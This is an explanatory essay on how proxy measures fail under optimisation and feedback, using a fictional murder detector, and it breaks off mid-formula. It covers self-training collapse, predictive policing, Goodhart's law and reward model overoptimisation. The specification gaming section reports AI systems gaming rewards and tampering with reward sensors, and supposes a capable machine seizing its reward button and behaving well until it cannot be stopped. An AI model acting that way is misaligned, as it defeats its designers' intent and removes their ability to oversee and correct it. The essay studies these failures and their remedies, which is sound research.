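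*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) suggests why such collapses appear only when training uses many problems. The problems share the model's parameters, so a small shift towards one answer can spread to all of them and grow. Removing this shared direction of change from a small language model stopped the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In simulations, models that were confident at the start did not collapse. The watchbirds also share what they learn, so when one bird makes a mistake about a steer, the others learn it too.

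A model can also judge its answers one at a time instead of taking a vote. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems using their own verdicts on their answers, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while true accuracy stayed at 20 per cent. When instructed to recompute the answer, the judge still passed about 72 per cent of wrong answers, but it passed only 1.2 per cent when it had to commit to its own answer first.

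Other work has found much less drift. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on text written by the one before. When every new model started from the same original model, the trait usually stayed constant or faded. It grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials that used free-form documents. Training on chat replies also rarely strengthened a trait, and in one case where it did, adding two more examples to the 24 used to create the trait made it fade instead.

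The results were different when the researchers trained one model continuously to prefer its own recent replies to those of the original model. Traits often grew stronger from round to round, sometimes to an extreme, partly because the set-up rewarded the model for moving away from the original. When each round started again from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The watchbirds are closer to the continuous case because nobody resets them.

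These results suggest that self-training is safest when the model's first guesses are mostly right, true labels remain in the data, somebody checks progress against answers the model did not produce, and errors do not carry over indefinitely. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that adding true labels for well-chosen problems substantially reduced collapse. Engineers can also change the reward. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a fixed bonus for rare answers can prevent collapse, but only if it is added at the right stage of the calculation. Better voting methods also reduce confirmation bias, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out.

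### Patrols that follow their own records

A detector can also distort its data by determining where anyone looks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers record crimes where they patrol, and these records influence where the software sends them next. The researchers modelled this with an urn of coloured balls:

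1. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball for one in area B.
2. Every day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. An officer goes to the area that matches its colour.
3. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B.
4. If the officer finds one, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

If the urn contains n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the probability that the next added ball is red is n_Aλ_A/(n_Aλ_A + n_Bλ_B). To learn the true crime rates, the system would need this probability to be λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). The ball counts distort the probability because they determine where the officer goes.

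When two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols each receives depends on the starting records and chance. In Oakland, California, the two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal, the first would receive about 62 per cent of the patrols indefinitely, give or take 3 points.

When the rates differ even slightly, one area eventually receives all the patrols. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the urn settles on the 11 per cent area with probability 1. But if each area started with ten records, the model's average path would take roughly 350 billion recorded crimes to give that area 90 per cent of patrols. The shift is much faster if old records expire, because each new record then counts for more.

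Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of policing in which old records expired, using estimates of drug use in Oakland as the true crime rates. Of the patrols split between the two busiest areas, the busiest should have received 56.7 per cent, but its share moved towards 100 per cent. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

The researchers' remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If police spend 90 per cent of their days in area A, the system ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they find there and 10 per cent of those they find in area B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the system then adds records for each equally fast. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares in the urn model and in PredPol, a commercial system, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

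The remedy depends on officers finding crimes, and residents reporting them, at rates that match the true crime rates, but real crime reports are often skewed. It also corrects only for where the police look. If it were applied to the watchbirds, extra patrols over Chicago would no longer make murder seem more common there, but the birds would still count the slaughter of a steer as murder.

### Predictions that change the outcome

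A detector that never learns can still become less accurate if the cases change. *PromptOps* (2026) describes "judge drift", in which a fixed language model that grades other models' outputs gradually stops agreeing with people because users or policies have changed. In *performative prediction*, the predictions themselves cause the change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers train a model, its use changes the world, and they retrain it on data from the changed world.

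Loans are a common example. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that a bank's prediction about a borrower determines the interest rate, which in turn affects the borrower's finances. Suppose a borrower's actual risk of default is 10 per cent plus half the predicted risk, because a higher prediction means higher payments. A prediction of 10 per cent then leads to a risk of 15 per cent. If the bank retrains its model and predicts 15 per cent, the risk rises to 17.5 per cent. With further retraining, the prediction and the risk both settle at 20 per cent. The prediction is then correct, but half of the risk exists only because of it.

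*Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this kind of influence made accurate economic forecasts impossible. Later scholars showed that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes if outcomes vary continuously with forecasts. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) argues that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data. He adds that such predictions are often undesirable. In the loan example, a perfectly accurate bank could be making its clients poorer.

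Predictions can also prevent what they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic may persuade drivers to take another road, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict some illnesses in order to prevent them. A watchbird likewise makes its own prediction false when it prevents a murder. If it records the result as "no murder", its successes look like false alarms. If it records "murder prevented" every time, it can never discover a false alarm, and it will count a driver stopped while reaching for his ignition key as a confirmed murderer.

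### When clear cases become rare

The birds cut violent crime in half, and then in half again, before they turn on the slaughterhouse worker. People also sometimes widen a category when examples of it become rarer, as *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed in seven experiments with students at Harvard.

In one experiment, 48 participants looked at 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time, and said whether each person was a threat. The faces ranged from very threatening to not very threatening, according to earlier ratings. For half the participants, faces from the threatening half of the range made up 50 per cent of the first 200 faces, then gradually fell to 6 per cent. These participants began to call some faces threatening that they would have called harmless earlier. The others continued to see equal numbers from each half,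 and their judgements stayed the same.

In another experiment, 84 participants acted as an ethics committee and judged 240 research proposals. For some participants, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, or roughly three of the last 72. These participants became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that supposedly relieves itching but actually causes it.

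The researchers also tested the effect with coloured dots. When blue dots became rare, participants called more of the purple dots blue, even if the researchers had warned them that blue dots would become rarer. The effect persisted when the researchers asked participants to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who did best. When blue dots became more common instead, the category narrowed.

Later studies have found that the effect depends on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study in which volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions, people who were told whether each answer was right became less willing to report disease when it was rare. Without feedback, the category widened only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking for fake identity documents, suggests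 that observers without feedback use their own earlier answers instead. Someone who has said "no threat" many times in a row may start to count more faces as threats.

Learning from examples does not always widen a category either. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on two categories, one of which became rare. When tested on data where that category was still rare, the network recognised nearly every member of the common category but only 61 per cent of the rare one, so it had narrowed the rare category. Unlike the students, the network had learned from correct labels.

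A murder detector trained on correct labels might therefore start to miss murders as they became rare. But if human reviewers labelled its new cases without feedback, and began to call ambiguous cases murder once they rarely saw clear ones, the detector could still learn a wider category from their labels.

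## What happens when the proxy is optimised

A detector can stop tracking murder once somebody gains by changing its reading, even if nobody changes its rule and it never relabels its own data. The criminologists' first apparatus only signalled its reading with a flash of light, which did not affect anyone's brain wave. But a city could train a machine to lower its residents' readings by any means it can find, or pay police chiefs according to how far the readings in their districts fall. Residents who had heard about the shocks would also want low readings. The readings could then fall a long way even if no murders were prevented.

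Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting measures that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The popular version of the law, usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Thomas and Uminsky point out that training a neural network turns a measure into a target by definition, because training searches for the settings that most improve a numerical score.

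People do the same without machines. In the 2000s, the English health service set a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency department, kept patients waiting in ambulances queued outside, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey said they were.

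### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal failures can occur when someone only selects the people with the highest proxy readings. Causal failures require someone to intervene, and adversarial failures require another party with different aims.

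A *regressional* failure occurs with every inexact measure, because selecting high readings also selects for errors. People reach the top of the list partly because they strongly intend to kill and partly because the sensor read too high, so their intentions are weaker on average than their readings suggest. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Height and ability are correlated, but the tallest players will be worse than the general trend implies.

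An *extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship between the proxy and the harm. Suppose the criminologists recorded people in ordinary quarrels and found that a stronger wave made an attack more likely. The strongest waves in a whole city might come from people having epileptic seizures, who are in no state to attack anyone. Police who set a very high threshold to catch only the most dangerous people would then find only people having seizures. The criminologists may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that curves outside the range they studied. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

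A *causal* failure occurs when someone changes the reading without affecting the goal. Suppose an intention to kill causes agitation, and agitation causes the brain wave. If a man wants to kill his brother over an inheritance, a mild sedative will calm him and lower the wave, but it won't remove his motive, and he may still kill him. Turning down the sensor's amplifier would lower the reading without even reducing his agitation.

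An intervention can reduce the harm and still make the proxy less reliable. If drinking raises both the wave and the risk of violence, closing the bars could reduce both. But the wave predicted violence partly because it was linked to drinking, so it would become a poorer guide to which sober people are about to kill.

In an *adversarial* failure, people or machines respond to the measure for their own purposes. Someone who intends to kill, and knows that the police act on the reading, has a reason to keep it low. The readings therefore become least reliable for the people the police most want to find. Incentives can also create adversaries. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and that people bred cobras to collect it. A police force that earned a bonus for every murder it prevented would similarly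 benefit from more quarrels.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear as optimisation increases, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A trial that optimises the proxy only lightly may therefore reveal only the mildest of them. An adversary also has good reason to behave normally until the trial is over.

### What a high reading implies

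The regressional case has a simple formula. Let G be the strength of a person's intention to kill and M the reading, with M = G + error. Suppose that G and the error are independent, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and both average zero. The expected intention of somebody with a given reading is then

E[G | M] = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a reading of 4 implies an expected G of 2. The error accounts for the other 2. If both variances are 1, only about one person in 430 with a reading of 4 has an intention of 4 or more.

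An operator who knows the variances can halve every reading and be right on average, but the police would still pick out the same people because halving does not change the order of the readings. The order changes only if the errors have a more unusual pattern. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the error is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. A reading of 10.5 then almost certainly means an intention of 0.5, while a reading of −8 means an intention of 2, so the person with the much lower reading is more dangerous.

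When errors follow a normal distribution, a higher reading always implies a stronger intention, even if the true increase is only half as large as it appears. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this can fail if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are not very rare. Under a normal distribution, an error of eight standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one of four. Under a power law, one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, an error twice as large might be only six times rarer.

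Suppose, in their example, that G ranges evenly from 0 to 1, that the error follows a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^2.5, and that everyone with a reading M above 3 is flagged. A person with no intention to kill (G = 0) is flagged only if the error exceeds 3. Such errors exceed 3 by 2 on average, so the average reading of these people, once flagged, is 5. A person with the strongest intention (G = 1) is flagged if the error exceeds 2. Such errors exceed 2 by about 1.3 on average, so the average reading of these people, once flagged, is about 4.3. Among those flagged, higher readings therefore tend to belong to people with weaker intentions, and M and G are negatively correlated.

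The flagged group still has a higher average intention than the population. Somebody with a G of 1 is 2.8 times as likely to pass the threshold of 3 as somebody with a G of 0. But if the police raise the threshold to 100, that ratio falls to 1.03, because passing then depends almost entirely on the error. As the threshold rises, the average intention of the flagged group first rises and then falls back towards the population average. A very strict detector of this kind would be no better or worse than choosing people at random.

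El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is about 48 per cent for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent for 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A murder detector has to pick out something like one scan in 7 million, so by this rule its correlation would have to be practically perfect. The rule does not always apply, because when the goal also has a power-law distribution, the threshold can be much lower. In one of their examples it was around one in 4 million.

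### When the error depends on the goal

The analysis so far assumes that the error is independent of the intention, which is unlikely for a bodily signal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and distinguishes four outcomes by what happens to the goal as the threshold on the measure rises without limit.

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
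|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure stops being informative, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign whether or not they are correlated. Their covariance, which measures how they vary together, changes only how much of a high reading reflects the goal. Suppose the goal, G, has a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1. With no covariance, a reading of 10 implies an expected G of 8. With a covariance of 1, the expected G is about 7.1. With a covariance of −1, it is 10, because the error then tends to lower the reading in people with the strongest intentions.

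Unless the goal varies more than the error, a higher reading can imply less intention. For example, if the variance of G is 1, the variance of the error is 4 and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point on the reading implies a quarter of a point less intention. A sensor would behave this way, even before anyone optimised anything, if the most determined killers were also much the calmest, as Greco is.

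Results are worst when the error has a heavy tail and depends on G. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors fall mainly on people with the smallest G, as if a sensor went badly wrong only for people too terrified to hurt anybody. G averages 1 in the population, but about 0.01 among people with readings above 10. Giving the error a lighter tail makes G fall faster in this case, to an average of about 0.0001, the reverse of what the independent case might suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already proved that the expected goal can fall without limit when the error depends on the goal, even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

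El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation in which the dependence comes from feedback. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what he has already seen, and the measure underestimates how easily they shift. Across the candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Among 100,000 candidates, the highest real satisfaction was 56,539, but the candidate that scored highest on the measure had a real satisfaction of 986. The researchers present the result as suggestive rather than compelling, because the model is invented.

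### Over-optimised reward models

The best-known measurements of the effect come from chatbot training. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so the chatbot is heavily optimised for a proxy of what people prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how much of this pressure a reward model could withstand. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for human judges and called its scores the gold reward. As proxies, they used smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the larger model's judgements. The chatbots came from the GPT-3 family.

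They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In *reinforcement learning*, the chatbot itself changes so as to earn higher scores. Either way, the gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. The fitted curves for the gold reward R were

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
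- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. The α term captures the early gains, and the β term captures the losses that overtake them.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward on the best-of-n curve peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero when d is 4, or the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose this form of curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning had to move much further from the original chatbot than best-of-n did to produce the same gains and losses.

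Reward models that were larger or trained on more data withstood more optimisation. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger chatbot hardly changed the amount of over-optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

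They connected the curves to the four variants. Normally distributed regressional error cannot explain the fall, since under the formula above the goal always rises with the measure. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model could learn that longer is always better, and the chatbot would keep lengthening its answers after this stopped helping. They believed adversarial failure did not arise because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were.

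The experiment is old, and its chatbots were tiny by current standards. It deliberately used the gold model in place of people's judgements, so it did not measure the gap between what people choose and what they want. The general pattern has reappeared since, as in Zhou's 2026 models, which began to pass their own checks more often without getting any more answers right.

### Why the goal rises and then falls

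In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in settings simple enough to analyse completely, such as small grids that a player crosses to reach an exit. They generated a random true reward for each setting, blended it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality, and optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. That share depends on the settings and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens in real systems.

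Their explanation is geometric. Every possible way of behaving, or *policy*, corresponds to a point in a space, and the limits on what is possible form flat walls around that space. Optimisation moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true goal fastest, both rise at first. When the path hits a wall, it turns to run along the wall, still raising the proxy, but the new direction may lead away from the true goal.

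A hypothetical city can spend money on mediators, who settle quarrels, and on sedatives. One unit of either lowers the average reading by one point. One unit of mediation prevents ten murders a year, while one unit of sedation causes five, because sedated people cannot defend themselves. Both lower the reading equally, so a machine trained to lower it increases both together. After one unit of each, the reading is down by two points and the city has five fewer murders a year. The city then runs out of mediators, so the machine can lower the reading further only with sedatives. One more unit returns murders to their original number, and another leaves the city with five more a year than it had at the start.

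The sensor worked the same way throughout. The proxy undervalued mediation from the beginning, but this did no harm while the machine could increase both.

Karwowski and colleagues turned this account into a rule for when to stop:

1. Estimate θ, the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true goal. An angle of zero means that the two rank all policies identically.
2. At each step, divide the gain in the proxy by the distance moved in the space of policies.
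3. Stop as soon as the result falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's own direction vector.

In the city, the angle is about 72 degrees and the vector's length is √2, so the cut-off is about 1.34. The machine gains about 1.41 points per unit of distance while it adds both mediators and sedatives, but only 1 with sedatives alone, so it stops when the mediators run out. If the city had known that the angle was at most 30 degrees, the cut-off would have been 0.71 and the machine could have kept adding sedatives, because any goal within 30 degrees of the proxy would also have improved.

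The rule prevented the drop in every experiment. But it is pessimistic, because it stops before performance on the worst possible goal within the angle begins to fall, and the real goal may not be the worst one. On average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the setting. It also needs an estimate of θ. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee fails and the result can be as bad as with no rule. To estimate θ for a murder detector, the city would need an independent way to find out how many murders each policy prevents.

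### Specification gaming and reward tampering

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when a machine satisfies an objective without doing what its designers intended. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions two classic cases. In the first, the designers of a boat-racing game used points as a proxy for racing well, and a trained system went round in circles collecting items that earned points instead of following the course. In the second, a reward model used a camera's view as a proxy for whether a robot had grasped an object. The robot put itself between the object and the camera, and the reward model wrongly counted this as a grasp.

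*Reward tampering* is a special case in which the machine interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. If a machine is rewarded for low murder readings, disconnecting the sensor would be tampering, while sedating people would only be gaming the objective. The boundary is not sharp, because a designer might reasonably count a robot blocking a camera's view as interference with the sensor, even though the camera is undamaged.

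Tampering could become more attractive as machines become more capable. Demski and Garrabrant describe a machine whose programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like. A sufficiently capable machine could get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want. It might also behave well until nobody could stop it.

Skalse and colleagues proposed the first formal definition of a hackable proxy. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns under the proxy and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true goal. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

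J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy score and worsen the goal. For example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If its reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one, so this proxy is hackable. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the goal than another.

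Even this safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else with one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first scores higher on the proxy, 1 to 0.9, but lower on the true reward, 1 to 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that once all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. When only a finite list of policies is available, other unhackable proxies always exist.

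By this standard almost every proxy is hackable, which limits what the label can reveal about any particular one. It shows that some change could raise the proxy and harm the goal, but not that training would ever make that change. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to ordinary behaviour instead. They start from a *base policy*, such as the way people drive now, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation with the true reward in the situations and actions that arise under it. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together in normal traffic. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did:

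J₂(π_proxy) < J₂(π_base).

Suppose ordinary policing leaves a city with 50 murders a year. A machine that minimises the readings is hacking in this sense if it leaves the city with 60, but not if it leaves it with 45, even if a better machine could have achieved 20. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the definition fitted what happened in four more realistic settings, including traffic control and the regulation of blood glucose. In each setting, the proxy correlated with the goal under the base policy, but the correlation broke down once training optimised the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition to prove that, under the conditions of its main theorem, the reward functions it repairs cannot lead to hacking.

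### When pursuing the proxy still helps

Pursuing a proxy often improves the goal. In the example with normal distributions of equal variance, the correlation between reading and intention is 0.71 in the whole population and only 0.30 among the people with the top 1 per cent of readings. But the average intention in that top group is 1.9 standard deviations above the population's. The readings are poor at ranking people within the group, yet police who had to choose 1 per cent of the population to watch would do much better with the readings than without them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in the normal case the correlation approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, but extremely slowly.

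Errors with somewhat heavier tails can still be harmless. One example is an exponential distribution, in which each extra unit of error is rarer by the same factor. If errors follow this distribution and the goal has an upper limit, stricter selection eventually stops improving the goal but never makes it worse. When the error is small, the goal levels off close to its maximum. If large values of the goal are more common than large errors, the highest readings become better guides to the goal, because an extreme reading is then more likely to come from an extreme case than from a faulty sensor.

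Mild optimisation also captures much of the benefit. With the invented coefficients for best-of-n, choosing the best of ten answers gives 83 per cent of the greatest possible gain, while reaching the full gain takes about 150 answers. In four-fifths of the experiments that Karwowski and colleagues ran, the true reward never dropped, even under the strongest optimisation they applied.

Whether it is safe to optimise a proxy depends on how large its rare errors are and whom they affect, and an ordinary test reveals little about either. If one person in a million produces a reading a hundred times too high, a trial on 10,000 people will most likely include no such person, but a detector that scans a whole city for its highest readings will find such people on the first day.

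## Design methods that narrow the gap

Because tests seldom include the rare cases that cause the worst errors, many proposed remedies try to make a machine cautious about anything unlike its training examples. Others change the objective, describe the category in words, or limit the damage from a wrong detection. The surgeon and the calm hired killer are good test cases for all these remedies. Macintyre's definition wrongly counts the surgeon as a murderer, a bodily sensor misses the killer, and a remedy can easily fix one of these errors by making the other worse.

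### Conservative concepts

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine showing a machine 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then telling it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also cover extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make but not what anyone wanted. The narrowest possible rule also fails, because it covers only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set, and the machine cannot copy any of those exactly. A *conservative concept* lies between the two. Arbital's reference page *AI alignment* uses the example of burritos, where the machine is given some examples and draws a fairly simple boundary that lets in as few things as possible.

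A conservative murder detector would learn from the same labelled examples as any other. The algorithm would look for the narrowest simple rule that covers every known murderer, and the detector would respond only to people who fit that rule. All 50 killers in the training set were highly aroused, violent and acting unlawfully, so the rule would require all three. The detector would not respond to the surgeon, the boxer or the frightened bystander, but it would also miss the hired killer, because he is calm.

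That drawback matters more for a detector than for a manufacturer, because a machine can still make screwdrivers if it overlooks some good designs, while a detector that overlooks a whole class of murderers fails at part of its job. Taylor and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a reasonable conservative concept. One of their suggestions is to include only unambiguously positive cases, which requires a way to find the ambiguous ones.

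### Sending ambiguous cases to a person

Taylor and colleagues call this *inductive ambiguity identification*. They describe one method for it, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008:

1. Start with a list of candidate rules.
2. Discard every rule that conflicts with the labelled examples.
3. When a new case arrives, apply all the remaining rules. If they agree, give their answer.
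4. If they disagree, output "don't know", get a label from a person, and discard the rules that conflict with it.

Suppose the list contains the three rules from the murder example: high arousal, violence to a living thing, and the unlawful intentional killing of a person. All three fit the training set. Only the violence rule classifies the surgeon's case as murder, so the machine requests a label from a person. The person answers that surgery is not murder, which eliminates the violence rule. The two remaining rules give different results for the hired killer, so the machine requests another label. The person answers that this is murder, which eliminates the arousal rule and leaves only the legal rule. If the labels are correct, a list of n rules never needs more than n − 1 requests, because each answer removes at least one rule.

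The result depends heavily on which rules are on the list. If the designers had left out the legal rule, the question about the surgeon would have eliminated the violence rule and left only the arousal rule. With no other rule to compare it against, the machine would have confidently failed to flag the hired killer. Taylor and colleagues note that the method offers useful guarantees only if one of the rules on the list is correct, which they identify as a strong assumption.

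Listing every possible rule avoids that problem but makes the machine useless. If it considered all 64 rules that fit the training set, it would have to ask about each of the six new combinations of facts. With 20 yes-or-no facts instead of three, it would have to ask about more than a million combinations. When Taylor and colleagues wrote, efficient methods of this kind existed only for simple sets of rules.

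*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time, and includes both answers when a case is ambiguous. It needs weaker assumptions about the rules, but the guarantee is an average over cases. In a city that makes 365 million scans a year, a 5 per cent failure rate would mean about 18 million sets a year that leave out the right answer.

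### Training rules to disagree

Large neural networks do not come with a short list of candidate rules. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train a network to produce several. They need labelled training data and a second, unlabelled collection from the place where the classifier will work. Their network has two or more outputs, called heads, each of which is a separate classifier. Training minimises the sum of three quantities:

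- each head's error on the labelled data
- the mutual information between the heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's
- a penalty on any head whose share of positive answers differs from an expected share, so that no head can give everybody the same answer.

The second quantity makes the heads' answers nearly independent, not opposite. A rule and its exact opposite use the same feature, so training for opposite answers would not uncover a new feature. In the second stage, a person labels the few unlabelled cases on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that gets the most right.

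Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds in which every waterbird in the training set had water behind it and every landbird had land. A classifier could get a perfect training score by using only the background. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background for which each classifier was least accurate. An ordinary pair of separately trained classifiers scored 34.8 per cent, because both tended to learn the easiest feature. Letting a person choose between the two raised the score only to 36.0 per cent. Two heads trained to disagree scored 82.4 per cent after the choice. With four labels, the method did better than two alternatives that used 128.

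It also reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best competing method listed. On a set of celebrity photographs, however, its accuracy was only 55.0 per cent on the group where it did worst. A competing method reached 81.1 per cent on this measure when the researchers tuned it with labels that identified the groups, but only 40.6 per cent without those labels.

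For the murder detector, the unlabelled data could be footage from streets and hospitals. Suppose one head learns the arousal rule and the other learns the violence rule. The heads disagree about the surgeon and the hired killer, so a person labels both. The arousal head is right only about the surgeon and the violence head only about the killer, so they tie, and keeping either would be a mistake. If the developers notice the tie, they can see that they need a third rule.

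Murder's rarity is a further difficulty. If both heads flag almost nobody, one head's answer reveals almost nothing about the other's, even when the heads are identical, so the mutual information is close to zero before training has separated them. Developers would probably have to fill the unlabelled collection with fights, operations and people holding weapons. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version that needs no separate unlabelled collection, but a person still has to settle any disagreement it finds.

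Human labellers sometimes disagree too, and according to *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), how they disagree determines whether developers should encourage or suppress disagreement between models. If three of nine labellers believe that killing a steer is murder, two heads that disagree about whether it is may be reproducing a moral dispute that more labels would not settle.

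Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has worked on the more general aim under the name *concept extrapolation*. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines it as safely extending a feature that a machine learned in one setting to other settings, and treats retraining during use as essential. The watchbirds also retrain during use, and their concept of murder ends up covering ploughs. Lee and colleagues' method differs in that people supply the new labels.

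Theory has not yet settled how many separate requirements people must supply. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends a standard theory of learning from examples to learning from proxies, each with its own cases, measure of error and limit on acceptable error. It studies how many proxies a learner must see before it will do well on unseen ones from the same family. The answer depends on assumptions about how the seen and unseen proxies are related. For example, a detector that meets requirements about streets, hospitals and boxing rings will meet one about prisons only if prisons resemble those places in the relevant ways.

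### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Macintyre's five conditions worked well in the cases he had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a machine should treat an objective as evidence of what its designer wanted in the cases the designer had in mind, not as a complete definition. In the paper's main example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer tests it on dirt and grass, and forgets that there might be lava. A robot that follows the objective literally may drive through lava, because nothing in the objective penalises doing so.

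The method takes in the stated objective, a model of the setting for which the designer wrote it, and a range of possible true objectives. It returns a probability for each of these. Write w̃ for the stated objective, M̃ for the original setting and w for a possible true objective. The update is

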